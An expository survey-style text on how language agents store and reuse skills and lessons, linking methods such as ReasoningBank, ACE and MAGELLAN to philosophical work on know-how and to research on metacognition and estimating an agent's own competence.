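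For a new task, ReasoningBank uses embeddings to find the most similar past task and copies the memory items from that task into the prompt. The agent must consider at each step whether to use them. In one example, a user of a shopping site asks for the date of their first purchase. Without memory, the agent looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. With a memory item about checking the full order history, it found the right date.

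Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on 684 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map site. Compared with using no memory, it raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agent Workflow Memory reached 44.1%, 47.6% and 40.8% with the same models, so with Claude it did slightly worse than no memory. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, ReasoningBank raised the share of bugs fixed by Gemini 2.5 Flash from 34.2% to 38.8%.

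On the shopping site, the agent succeeded on 46.5% of tasks with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from failures too. Agent Workflow Memory's success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it received failed trajectories, presumably because it turned them into routines for the agent to follow. Failures thus seem to help only when the method treats them differently from successes.

In a further version, the agent attempts each task five times, and the model compares the attempts before writing any items. This resembles ExpeL's pairing of failed and successful trajectories. The further version raised the WebArena result with Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.8% to 51.8% but used much more computation.

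All of this depends on a judge that makes many mistakes. On the shopping site, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged only 72.7% of attempts correctly. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality and found that results were similar for accuracies between 70% and 90% and best with a perfect judge. Sensible advice can be useful even if it came from an attempt that was judged wrongly. Wrong verdicts would do more harm in a record of which tasks the agent can do, because each one would become a false entry.

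### Small edits instead of rewriting

ReasoningBank only adds new items, so its store grows with every task. An alternative is to have a model rewrite the entire memory each time and keep it short. *Agentic Context Engineering* by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describes a case where this failed badly. The agent was tested on AppWorld, where it writes code to control simulated email, payment, music and other everyday apps. It used Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method that rewrites the agent's notes after each task. After 60 tasks the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved without notes.

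Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. Their method, ACE, stores lessons as separate bullet points. Each bullet has an identifier, a short text, and two counters for how often it was helpful or harmful. The same model plays three roles. As Generator it attempts the task and marks which bullets helped or misled it, as Reflector it draws lessons from the trajectory, and as Curator it writes these lessons as new bullets. Ordinary code then inserts the bullets, updates the counters and merges near-duplicates, so no step rewrites the whole list.

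Suppose one bullet is advice to go through every page of a payment history before adding up the amounts, and on a later task the agent forgets to exclude payments from the previous year. ACE can add a bullet about checking dates without changing the first. If the model instead rewrote the whole document, it might merge both lessons into "be careful with payment histories", which is shorter but much less useful.

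With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the base model, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4% when it could consult correct solutions while building up its bullets. Without those solutions, relying on signals such as whether code ran, it reached 57.2%. To test the effect of small edits, the researchers also ran ACE with full rewriting on AppWorld's normal test tasks. This version scored 56.9%, only slightly above the 53.3% without any notes, while ACE with small edits scored 70.3%. Since the rest of the method was the same, this is good evidence that full rewriting caused the lower score.

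ACE does less well when the agent can't tell whether it was right. Running code produces errors that the agent can learn from, but labelling terms in financial reports does not. On one such labelling task, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE learned as it went along without correct answers, and rose to 76.7% when it had them. The researchers also had a model insert harmful lessons. The score dropped from 78.3% to 76.1% when one update in five was harmful. When every update was harmful, it dropped to 66.7%, which is below the level without notes.

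Among the text stores described so far, ACE's counters come closest to a track record for each entry. However, they record the Generator's opinion of a bullet rather than the outcomes of the tasks in which it appeared, so if the agent misjudges why it succeeded, the counters will contain the same error. The long list also more than doubled the text the model had to process per task, although Zhang and colleagues found that reusing earlier computation for the unchanged parts offset much of the added computation.

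### The Agent Skills format

In the methods above, a model writes the memory. People can also write skill documents, and a common format lets different agents use them. Anthropic developed the Agent Skills format and released it as an open standard, which many other agent products have adopted. A skill in this format is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which must have a name, a description and instructions. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates.

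An agent loads these folders in three stages. At startup it reads only the name and description of each skill. When a task seems to match a description, it reads the full instructions. While following them, it opens further files or runs scripts as needed. An agent can therefore have many skills available without filling its context window.

A toolmaking skill for the Minecraft agent might have the description "Makes wooden and stone tools. Use when a task needs a pickaxe, axe or shovel." The agent would see only these two sentences of the skill until someone asked it to mine stone. It would then open SKILL.md, read that stone tools require a wooden pickaxe, and perhaps run a script that counts the planks in its inventory. If the instructions also warned that the skill fails in deserts, the agent would learn this only after choosing the skill.

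At startup, the descriptions are the agent's only information about its own library, and they are claims by whoever wrote them. The format doesn't require evidence that a skill works or any mention of the model that tested it. A folder containing a routine the agent has used a hundred times can look the same as one containing a routine it has never tried.

### How skill documents change

*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies such documents on GitHub, where programmers share code and record each revision as a commit. It covers 84,200 skills and 750,898 commits from projects active between September 2025 and April 2026. It leaves out skills with three or fewer commits, including any that were never revised. A language model labelled the contents and changes, and its labels matched human labels in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the type of label.

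Most of these skills consist only of text, and just 14.6% include scripts. Nearly all describe a procedure, but only 35.2% contain steps for checking the result and 49.6% explain what to do if something goes wrong. More than a quarter (28.9%) don't specify when an agent should use them, which matters because agents choose skills in this format by their descriptions.

Even among skills with several commits, 58.5% changed fewer than five times after their creation. About 4% changed more than 20 times, and most of those were larger packages tied to a particular software project. Successive changes came within a week of each other in 83.1% of cases and more than a month apart in only 6.0%. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a period of rapid adjustment based on early use, after which a skill stays unchanged. It may then become outdated without anyone noticing.

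The researchers looked more closely at 5,628 skills with more than ten commits. Developers mostly made small additions and refinements, such as adding background knowledge, extending a procedure or adjusting a description so that agents would find the skill more easily. Only 2.4% of changes altered the overall structure, while about 13% simplified the text or removed duplicates. Developers rarely revised the parts about checking results (4.7% of changes) or recovering from errors (7.1%). One exception is a skill for a programming tool called Tilt, to which a developer added commands for confirming that an update had taken effect.

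The study can't show whether these edits made agents more successful, because nobody ran the skills before and after each change. Huang and colleagues did compare security before and after 876 commits meant to make a skill safer, using two automatic scanners. One scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15.2% of the commits and the other after 10.8%. For most commits, the number of serious risks reported didn't change. The scanners may have missed some improvements, but a developer's intention to fix a skill is evidently weak evidence that the skill now works as intended.

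### Code compared with text

The choice between code and text has had a small effect on success rates in the experiments so far. Wang, Mao and colleagues write the actions in their workflows as code, but they also tested a version with the actions in plain English. On Mind2Web, the agent got 45.1% of steps right with code and 45.4% with English, though it completed slightly more whole tasks with code (4.8% against 3.6%). The format also made little difference in the ASI experiments.

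Programs can be tested more directly than lessons written in words. A developer can run a program on its own and see whether it crashes, changes nothing or returns the wrong result. Li's survey lists unit tests (small automatic checks) and trial runs as the usual checks for programs, but only indirect checks for lessons in words. To find out whether "check the full order history" is good advice, someone has to give it to an agent and compare the agent's results with and without it. If the results don't improve, the advice may be wrong, or the agent may have ignored or misunderstood it. A SKILL.md folder contains both programs and written lessons, so a developer can run its scripts but has to judge the instructions by their effect on an agent.

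*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that stored workflows, insights and reflections are all inputs to a model that still decides every step. This makes each use slower and more expensive than running a program, but it lets the agent adapt. Wang, Mao and colleagues give the example of a function that books flights. It enters "New York" as the departure city and moves on to the next field, but many booking sites respond to a city name with a list of airports, and the function cannot choose from it. One of their written workflows has a step for this, "{best-popup-option}", which leaves the choice to the model once the list is on the screen. The workflow therefore works only with a model that can choose sensibly. Li rates written lessons as usable by any model and programs as usable by any model that can run them, but a lesson that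 one model can read and apply may be too vague for a weaker one.

Code and text also preserve different information about failure. A program can check for problems that its author foresaw and return a message such as "no logs in inventory". But if an agent never completes a task, it has no working program to store, so a library like Voyager's will contain nothing about that task. Text can describe a failed attempt as easily as a successful one, including what the agent tried and where it went wrong.

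In practice, most of that information disappears when a model turns the attempt into a lesson. ExpeL instructs GPT-4 not to mention the trials it has read, and ReasoningBank asks for strategies that don't refer to a particular request. A failed search might become the advice to use more precise search terms. The advice may well help, but a reader can't tell from it whether the agent ever completed the original task. ReasoningBank keeps that task and its full trajectory in the same file, but shows the agent only the titles and contents of the items. Neither method asks the model to write a sentence like "I have tried to book flights with two stopovers three times and never succeeded", though it would be easy to store as text.

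## Knowing how to do something and knowing that one can

The sentence "I have tried to book flights with two stopovers three times and never succeeded" would be no help to anyone booking a flight. It is a fact about the agent, not a procedure. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied the difference between these kinds of knowledge, mostly in people. Four things are easy to confuse here, and making an omelette can illustrate them:

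- Ability: the cook reliably produces an omelette when trying to make one.
- Know-how: the cook succeeds because of a grasp of how to do it, and not by luck. Philosophers disagree about what this grasp consists of.
- Instructions: the cook has a recipe, on paper or by heart.
- Knowledge of one's own ability: the cook can tell beforehand that the omelette will turn out well, and perhaps that a soufflé would not.

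A skill library clearly contains instructions. It is less clear whether it gives an agent any of the other three.

### Ryle's regress argument

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued against the common view that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then carrying it out. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim that comes to mind. The opponent could memorize them all and still play badly, without seeing which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

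Ryle's main argument, which also appears in the 1949 book *The Concept of Mind*, is that the picture leads to an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs it from three premises:

1. Anyone who performs an action uses their knowledge of how to perform it.
2. Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing some fact.
3. To use knowledge of a fact, one must contemplate that fact.

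A cook making an omelette uses know-how (the first premise). This know-how is knowledge of a fact (the second), for instance that eggs go on setting after they leave the pan, and the cook has to contemplate that fact (the third). But contemplating is also an action, so the cook must know how to do that too, which means knowing and contemplating a second fact, and so on without end. The cook could never start cooking. Ryle compares this to a world where people can get money only by borrowing it and nobody has any to lend. People do make omelettes, so at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the second.

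Defenders of the second premise reject one of the others. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that people turn a doorknob and push to leave a room without putting any thought about doorknobs into words, which counts against the third premise. The first premise is too broad, because someone who trips by accident isn't using knowledge of how to tumble, unlike a clown who tumbles on purpose. If the premise covers only intentional actions, the regress stops as soon as a person contemplates a fact without intending to, as a driver might on seeing a red light.

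A later version of the argument leaves out contemplation and relies only on the premise that using a fact requires knowing how to use it. This premise is harder to dismiss, since people can be good or bad at using what they know. But if using a fact always requires further know-how, using know-how might too, and Ryle would face the same regress. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether know-how is knowledge of facts.

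Ryle borrows an example from Lewis Carroll to show that adding more rules can't guarantee that someone will apply them. A pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but doesn't see that one follows from the other. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows, and more statements of the same kind don't help.

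If a language agent's base model misapplies a skill document, a developer can write a second document on how to apply the first, but the model has to apply that one too. At some point it must act correctly on a text without further text to guide it. The ability to do this is in the weights, which Sumers and colleagues count as the implicit part of procedural memory.

### Stanley and Williamson's reply

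In 2001 two philosophers revived the view that know-how is knowledge of facts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, based their argument on grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" contains an indirect question, and it is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question, such as that the station kiosk sells one. "Mary knows how to make pasta" has the same form, so Stanley and Williamson treat it the same way. Mary must know an answer to the question of how she could make pasta, and one recipe is enough. For a person $S$ and an activity $\varphi$, this gives

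$$S \text{ knows how to } \varphi \iff \text{for some way } w,\ S \text{ knows that } w \text{ is a way for } S \text{ to } \varphi.$$

This definition is too broad. Suppose Hannah can't ride a bicycle. She watches John ride past, and he truthfully tells her, "This is a way for you to ride a bike." Hannah now knows that John's way of riding is a way for her to ride, but she still doesn't know how to ride. Stanley and Williamson therefore also require that she think of this way under a "practical mode of presentation".

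They explain modes of presentation with another example, which Barker (2024) retells in *Knowing How and Being Able*. John sees a man whose trousers are on fire and doesn't realise he is looking in a mirror. He believes that the man's trousers are burning, but not that his own are, although he is that man. Similarly, Hannah and an experienced cyclist might know the same fact about riding but think of it differently.

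Many philosophers find this addition unsatisfying. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that it can't explain why someone could know that something is a way to swim and still not know how to swim. Others suspect that the "practical" mode is just know-how under another name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle's regress also returns, because one can still ask what makes a person think of the fact in the right mode. Noë (2005) concludes in *Against intellectualism* that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously.

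The grammar also varies between languages. Russian has a separate verb, *umet'*, for knowing how to do something in the sense of being able to do it. A Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano but can't (*ne umeet*) play it. Defenders of Stanley and Williamson answer that the first half of the sentence means only that John knows how one plays the piano, not how he could play it himself.

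### What follows for written procedures

Ryle sees a recipe as a by-product of know-how. People cooked well before writers such as Mrs Beeton, the author of a famous Victorian cookbook, described how they did it. Ryle thinks such rules are useful mainly to learners, and calls them "banisters for toddlers". He also points out that a recipe consists of commands, which can't be true or false. A workflow step such as "Type {search-term} into the search box" is also a command. It contains no information about who can carry it out or how often it works, so on Ryle's view an agent shows know-how only by what it does with its stored steps.

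Stanley and Williamson's definition gives written procedures a larger role, since a procedure can specify the way $w$. But for the agent to know how to do the task, the procedure must also be a way for this agent to do it, and the agent must grasp it practically. Because the known fact includes $S$, know-how on their account includes a little self-knowledge, that this way is open to me. This knowledge doesn't include how often the way works, and it doesn't cover tasks that the agent knows no way to do.

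The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the practical mode by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a system can execute, so a system that represents a task this way is able to do it. Voyager's programs fit the comparison quite well because they consist of commands that its character can carry out, while an agent with only a keyboard and a mouse could read the same code but not run it. However, an agent that can execute every step may still lack a dependable way of doing the task. Voyager's program for making planks, for example, contains only commands that its character can carry out, but it fails if the agent starts without a log.

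### Four hard cases

The four things from the omelette example come apart in cases that philosophers have discussed at length.

| Case | Ability | Know-how | Instructions | Knowledge of own ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesic patient who improves at mirror drawing | Yes, with instruction each day | Disputed | Only on the day | No |
| Ski instructor who can't do the stunt | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes, knows it is lacking |
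| Pianist who has lost both arms | Disputed | Probably yes | Not needed | Yes, knows playing is now impossible |
| Cookbook owner who has never cooked | Untested | No | Yes | No |

After brain surgery for epilepsy, the patient H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he didn't remember having done the task before and it didn't feel familiar. *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak, 2008) uses the case as a counterexample to Stanley and Williamson, because H.M. seems to have gained know-how without retaining any facts.

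Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, reply that H.M. received spoken instructions every day and used them. In a later study, amnesic patients who learned to use unfamiliar tools also improved only if someone explained the tools to them again each day. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that the improvement was in "motor acuity", the smoothness and precision of a movement, which is only one part of a skill. A skilled tennis player, for example, also has to know what a racket is for.

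Their reply may well be right about skill, but it doesn't change the last column of the table. H.M. got better at the task but had no memory from which he could have known that he had improved. A language agent would be in a similar position if its developers trained the base model further on successful episodes, because its performance would improve while its library stayed the same.

Stanley and Williamson use the example of a ski instructor to show that know-how doesn't require ability. In the fullest version, the instructor, Pat, has taught complex stunts for twenty years but has never been able to do them. Some of his students have competed in the Olympics. When researchers described the case to 190 people, 81% said that Pat knew how to do the stunts but was unable to do them.

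Barker argues that the example doesn't fit their own definition. Pat knows how one does the stunts, or how his students could do them. If he has severe arthritis, there is no way for Pat himself to do them, so he can't know of one. Other philosophers have tried to rescue the example by comparing Pat with Albert, a scientist who has never skied but has studied the mechanics of the stunts. Their intuition is that only Pat knows how to do them, because only his knowledge can guide action. Barker objects that Albert's knowledge could guide a skier too.

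Whichever side is right, a library made from Pat's lessons would be full of stunts Pat can't do. It might be excellent for his students, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a list of his own abilities. Pat himself wouldn't be misled, since he knows he can't do the stunts.

Most people would agree that a pianist who loses both arms in a car accident still knows how to play. To explain whether she has also lost the ability, Barker distinguishes general from specific ability. A pastry chef who has run out of butter keeps the general ability to make puff pastry but lacks the specific ability to make it now. Barker argues that the pianist likewise keeps the general ability to play the piano with hands and has lost only the opportunity to use it.

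Language agents can easily lose the means to use a skill they have. In the LiveCraft tests, the same base model did far worse at Minecraft when it used a keyboard and mouse in real time than when it used tool calls and could pause to think. An agent deciding whether to accept a task needs to know its specific ability, meaning what it can do under the conditions it will face.

People can also regain an ability without knowing it. The philosopher Kieran Setiya describes someone who has recovered from a paralysing injury but doesn't believe it. This person might still try to clench a fist and succeed, despite not knowing beforehand that they could.

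Owning a cookbook gives a person only instructions. Ryle remarks that nobody would call a person a good chef for citing Mrs Beeton's cookbook. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes learn how to do something just by reading a manual, and an experienced cook may need only one look at a new recipe. So the same page can give know-how to one reader and not to another. Whether a downloaded skill document gives an agent know-how depends on the agent's base model.

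Even a success can be weak evidence of ability. A five-year-old who hits the bullseye once doesn't have the ability to hit it at will, yet Voyager stores a program after a single approved run. The philosopher Katherine Hawley describes a person who succeeds reliably but misunderstands why. Susie smokes to annoy Joe, and it always works, but only because her habit of tapping on the cigarette packet annoys him. She is able to annoy Joe but doesn't know how she does it. If she switched from smoking to eating garlic, she would expect to keep annoying him but would probably fail. An agent that misjudges why an attempt succeeded can likewise wrongly expect to succeed at new tasks.

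### Metacognition

Ryle, Stanley and Williamson were mainly interested in know-how. Psychologists have paid more attention to whether people know their own abilities, which they study as metacognition. Nagel (2014), in *The Meanings of Metacognition*, observes that researchers have used the word for very different things. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, contrasts a narrow definition, "knowing what one knows", with a broader one that covers any ability to monitor and control one's own cognitive activity.

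The American psychologist John Flavell introduced the term "metacognition" in the 1970s. He included in it people's knowledge about themselves, tasks and strategies, and Liu and van der Schaar's recent framework for self-improving agents largely follows this division. A child who believes that she is better at arithmetic than at spelling has knowledge about herself. In one of Flavell's experiments, children studied a set of items until they felt sure they could recall all of them. The older children were usually right that they were ready, but the younger ones were usually wrong.

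The child's belief about arithmetic is a description of herself. The philosopher Joëlle Proust argues that metacognition can also work without such a description. In *Metacognitive Diversity* (2018), she gives the example of trying to remember Mark Twain's original surname. Someone who can't recall it at once may still have a "feeling of knowing", a sense that the name will come soon. That feeling can lead them to keep searching their memory, while someone without it is more likely to look the name up. A sense that a task is going easily or badly can guide effort in the same way.

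Proust calls this procedural metacognition. It doesn't require a concept of mind or self, so Proust thinks some other animals have it too. In some experiments, monkeys could decline a test, and they tended to do so when they were likely to get it wrong. Critics question whether this counts as metacognition if the animal doesn't represent its own mental states.

These feelings are useful, but they don't directly show what is in memory. According to *How does metacognition work*, a post on the Brains Blog, incorrect partial information can give a person a strong feeling of knowing. For example, someone who confidently remembers that Twain's surname began with a K may keep searching their memory for a long time.

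Like such feelings, the utilities in Soar and ACT-R influence which procedure the system chooses, although its own rules can't read them. If procedural metacognition is a form of self-knowledge, an agent could have some self-knowledge without storing any sentences about itself.

### A working test for a competence model

An agent's competence is what it can reliably do under stated conditions. A competence model is a representation from which the agent can tell which tasks it will succeed at and which it will fail. The following test for one is this reference's own proposal, and draws on both the philosophical cases and the research on metacognition. A competence model must:

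1. concern this agent and not only the task;
2. predict failures as well as successes;
3. change when the agent's ability changes;
4. affect what the agent chooses to do.

The first condition rules out the cookbook and the library of Pat's ski lessons. Every Minecraft player needs an iron pickaxe to mine gold ore, so that is a fact about the game, whereas it is a fact about this agent that it usually dies before it finds any iron. The agent includes the base model, the surrounding software and the interface, so SkillWeaver's usage logs were no longer about the right agent once they were passed to a weaker model.

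The second condition matters because a record of successes doesn't distinguish tasks the agent has repeatedly failed at from tasks it has never tried. An agent that expected to succeed at everything would be like Flavell's younger children. If it succeeded at 60 tasks out of 100, its predictions would be right 60% of the time, but they wouldn't help identify the 40 tasks it should leave to someone else.

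Ability comes in degrees, as Ryle noted of know-how in 1949, so the predictions can be probabilities. They also don't have to be in words, so a learned estimate of success could qualify. An agent may have a correct procedure and still predict failure, because it may run out of steps halfway through. Similarly, a mathematician may know a method for finding any digit of π but be unable to finish the calculation for an extremely distant digit.

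The third condition, drawn from the examples of the pianist, the person with the healed hand and H.M., is that the agent must have some process for correcting its competence model with new evidence, though not necessarily instantly. A record that was accurate last month can be too optimistic after a website changes its menus, or too pessimistic after the agent receives a better base model.

Ryle's lecture distinguishes "museum" from "workshop" possession of knowledge, which helps explain the fourth condition. A person may recite a list of road distances, including the one from Oxford to Henley. If he learns how far a village on the way is from Henley but can't work out its distance from Oxford, he has the knowledge only as a museum has its exhibits. Likewise, a log of failures is the agent's competence model only if the agent uses it when deciding whether to attempt a task, practise first,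 ask for help or decline. A log that only the developers read doesn't qualify, however accurate it is. The log can be in a file outside the base model, at least if one accepts Andy Clark and David Chalmers's view that a notebook can be part of a person's memory.

A cook's notebook could meet all four conditions. It might contain the line "My soufflés collapse about half the time in the old oven, but my omelettes are fine." The cook reads this line before choosing a menu for guests, and rewrites it after a month of practice or after buying a new oven. The cook would still need a recipe to make the soufflé.

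## Recording when a skill works

The cook's line about soufflés includes which oven the cook was using, how often the soufflés collapsed and, after the rewrite, whether practice has helped. No recipe contains these facts. An agent can learn about itself from a stored skill only if similar facts are added to it. In the 1990s, researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, developed a notation for some of these facts.

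### A starting set, a policy and a stopping rule

Li's description of a skill has a relevance condition, a body and a stopping condition. These three parts go back to *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which uses the word "option" for a course of action that can take many steps. An option is a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$ contains the situations in which the agent may start the option, the policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the termination condition $\beta$ gives the probability of stopping in each situation.

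For an option that opens a door, $I$ contains the situations with a door present, $\pi$ is the policy for reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and $\beta$ ends the option once the door is open. In another of their examples, a robot may start docking with its charger only when the charger is in sight, and it stops when it has docked or lost sight of the charger.

None of the three parts contains a success rate. A locked door belongs to $I$ as much as an unlocked one, and the docking option can end in success or failure. To plan with options, an agent therefore needs a separate model of where each option leads. For option $o$ started in situation $s$, one part of this model is

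$$p^{o}_{ss'} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, p(s', k),$$

where $p(s', k)$ is the probability that the option ends in situation $s'$ after exactly $k$ steps, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later outcomes count for less. (The other part predicts the reward collected on the way.) Suppose that opening the door works 80% of the time and always takes four steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value for "door open" is $0.8 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.52$. With $\gamma = 1$ it would simply be the success rate, 0.8.

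Sutton and colleagues demonstrate such models in a grid of four rooms, where a single move goes in the intended direction only two times in three. Their options take the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its exits. Planning with models of these options found the best way to a goal in one of the hallways from every cell after two rounds of calculation, while two rounds with single moves covered only the cells within two steps of the goal. The researchers supplied accurate models in advance, but a language agent has to estimate them from its own record.

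### Eight successes in ten trials

Suppose that a skill has succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. The raw rate is 0.8, but ten trials aren't many. A standard correction assumes a uniform prior, meaning that before the first trial every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the estimate is then

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2} = \frac{8+1}{10+2} = 0.75.$$

The skill's true success rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.48 and 0.94. With 80 successes in 100 trials, the estimate would be 0.79 and the range would narrow to about 0.71 to 0.87. Voyager stores a program after one approved run, which gives an estimate of 0.67 and a range from 0.16 to 0.99.

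Failures accumulate when an agent chains skills. If a task has three steps that each work independently with probability 0.75, all three succeed with probability $0.75^3 \approx 0.42$, so the agent will probably fail the task although it's fairly good at every step. For the chain to succeed with probability 0.75, each step would have to work with probability of about 0.91.

In practice, the steps are rarely independent, so a success rate means little without the starting conditions of the trials. For example, Voyager's program for making planks works only if the agent already has a log. If eight of its ten trials began with a log and succeeded, and the other two began without one and failed, the same formula gives an estimate of 0.9 with a log and 0.25 without. The overall figure of 0.75 is too low for a chain whose previous step always gathers logs, and much too high for an agent with an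 empty inventory.

A skill's success rate also means little without a scope, the range of tasks it applies to. Eight successful searches for headphones are good evidence that the skill will find speakers on the same website, but weak evidence that it will find flights on another.

### Predicting success before trying

Counting works only for tasks the agent has tried several times. For new tasks, the agent has to predict its own competence, which the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) lists among current approaches to self-improvement.

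In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) use such predictions to choose between plans. At each step of a household task in ALFWorld, the agent's base model, Mistral-7B, writes five possible continuations. A small network, trained on the outcomes of earlier episodes, estimates each continuation's chance of success, and the agent takes the first action of the one with the highest estimate. In one task, the agent had just picked up a bowl that it needed to clean. Two continuations that picked up the bowl again scored 0.63 and 0.64, and one that went on to the sink scored 0.87.

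After training on 140 tasks, the network made correct predictions 60% of the time on 134 new tasks, and the agent completed 84% of them. Five practice episodes per task raised prediction accuracy to 85% and the success rate to 90%. Reflexion, which learns from its comments on past attempts, completed 45% of the new tasks before practice and 51% after.

It's hard to tell how much of MUSE's lead came from its predictions. Valiente and Pilly also fine-tuned the base model on successful episodes, and MUSE was already far ahead when its predictions were still poor. Practice then raised the success rates of both MUSE and Reflexion by six points, although Reflexion doesn't predict its own success. A second version of MUSE, for a simulated robot arm, provides a cleaner comparison. It solved seven of ten new tasks, while the same system without self-assessment solved none.

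*A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that used its success rates to choose goals rather than plans. The agent, a small neural network rather than a language model, practised in the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a text game about elementary-school science. Hard goals there, such as boiling water, depend on easier ones, such as turning on the sink. The agent preferred goals it achieved about half the time, since it had little left to learn from easier goals and couldn't yet reach harder ones.

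This agent scored 87.3 on average over all goals. An agent that explored the same way but chose its goals at random scored 77.8. On the hardest goals, the scores were 76.4 and 55.5, but they varied so much between the ten training runs that the difference is less certain.

### Learning progress

An agent that chooses goals of medium difficulty can get stuck on one it can't improve at. If one of the goals were to guess the result of a coin toss, the agent would succeed half the time and keep practising forever. Choosing goals by learning progress, the change in the agent's competence at a goal over time, avoids this problem because learning progress on the coin toss is zero.

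The same eight successes in ten trials could come from an agent that is improving or one that is getting worse. If three of the first five attempts succeeded and all of the last five did, the formula above gives 0.57 for the first half and 0.86 for the second, an increase of 0.29. If the order were reversed, the estimate would fall by 0.29, perhaps because a website had changed its menus. Ideally an agent would practise the goals at which it is about to improve most, but it can't measure future progress, so most methods use recent progress instead. According to *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), these methods prioritize the tasks with the largest changes in either direction. A falling success rate can mean that the agent is forgetting something it could do before.

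### MAGELLAN

Estimating progress is difficult when there are tens of thousands of goals, because the agent will never try most of them twice. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an estimator that generalises from one goal to similar ones. The agent lives in Little-Zoo, a text environment built for the purpose. It can pick up objects, water a seed to grow a plant, feed the plant to a baby herbivore such as a cow, and feed the grown herbivore to a baby carnivore such as a lion. A goal combines an instruction with the objects in the scene. "Grow lion" is possible if the scene has water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion, but not if the water is missing. In the experiments, 80% of goals were impossible and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

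The agent uses Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million weights, and learns the tasks by reinforcement learning. MAGELLAN uses a second copy of the same model, with its own small set of trainable weights. The copy reads the goal and the scene, and a small network on top turns the copy's internal representation into a probability of success, $C(g)$. During training, MAGELLAN adjusts this estimator to fit the outcomes of the 5,000 most recent episodes. If the agent has just learned to grow tomatoes, the adjustment also raises the estimate for carrots, because the model represents the two goals similarly.

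MAGELLAN also keeps the last 100 versions of the estimator. It measures progress on a goal by asking the newest and the oldest version for their estimates and taking the difference:

$$\text{ALP}(g) = \big|\,C_{\text{new}}(g) - C_{\text{old}}(g)\,\big|.$$

The agent picks goals with a probability proportional to their absolute learning progress (ALP), apart from a share of random choices that shrinks from 100% to 20%. Gaven and colleagues compared this approach with four older ways of estimating progress.

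| Method | How it estimates success | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Eval-ALP | Regular tests on every goal | Enormous number of test episodes |
| EK-Eval-ALP | Regular tests on a sample from each group of goals | Many test episodes, and an expert must define the groups |
| Online-ALP | Recent attempts at the same goal | No information about untried goals |
| EK-Online-ALP | Recent attempts at any goal in the same group | An expert must define the groups |
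| MAGELLAN | A trained estimator | Slow to find the few possible goals at first |

The first experiment used sets of 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 goals. MAGELLAN's estimates were about as accurate as those of the methods with expert groups, and they required no test episodes. EK-Eval-ALP, which served as the reference, needed over 10,000 test episodes for every 1,000 episodes of training. The researchers compared averages over groups of goals, so the results don't show how accurate MAGELLAN was on any single goal.

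In the second experiment, the agent trained for 500,000 episodes on 25,000 goals. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined goal groups that reached a 90% success rate in all four categories (picking up objects, plants, herbivores and carnivores). EK-Online-ALP, which used such groups, still learned faster because its expert had put all the impossible goals into one group, which the agent could soon ignore, while MAGELLAN had to find the possible goals by random sampling.

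The researchers then tested predictions for goals that the agent had never practised. MAGELLAN's estimates differed from the agent's actual success rate by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for EK-Online-ALP and 0.53 for Online-ALP, which predicts failure at every unfamiliar goal. MAGELLAN did worst on carnivores, with an error of 0.30. Online-ALP had zero error there, but only because its agent never learned to grow carnivores, so predicting failure was always right.

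Predicting success at unfamiliar goals also helped the agent adapt. When the researchers replaced all the goals while the agent was learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN rated the new carnivore goals as promising and performed about as well as EK-Online-ALP. When they replaced the goals while the agent wasn't improving at anything, MAGELLAN had no progress to generalise from, and EK-Online-ALP was quicker to find new goals to learn.

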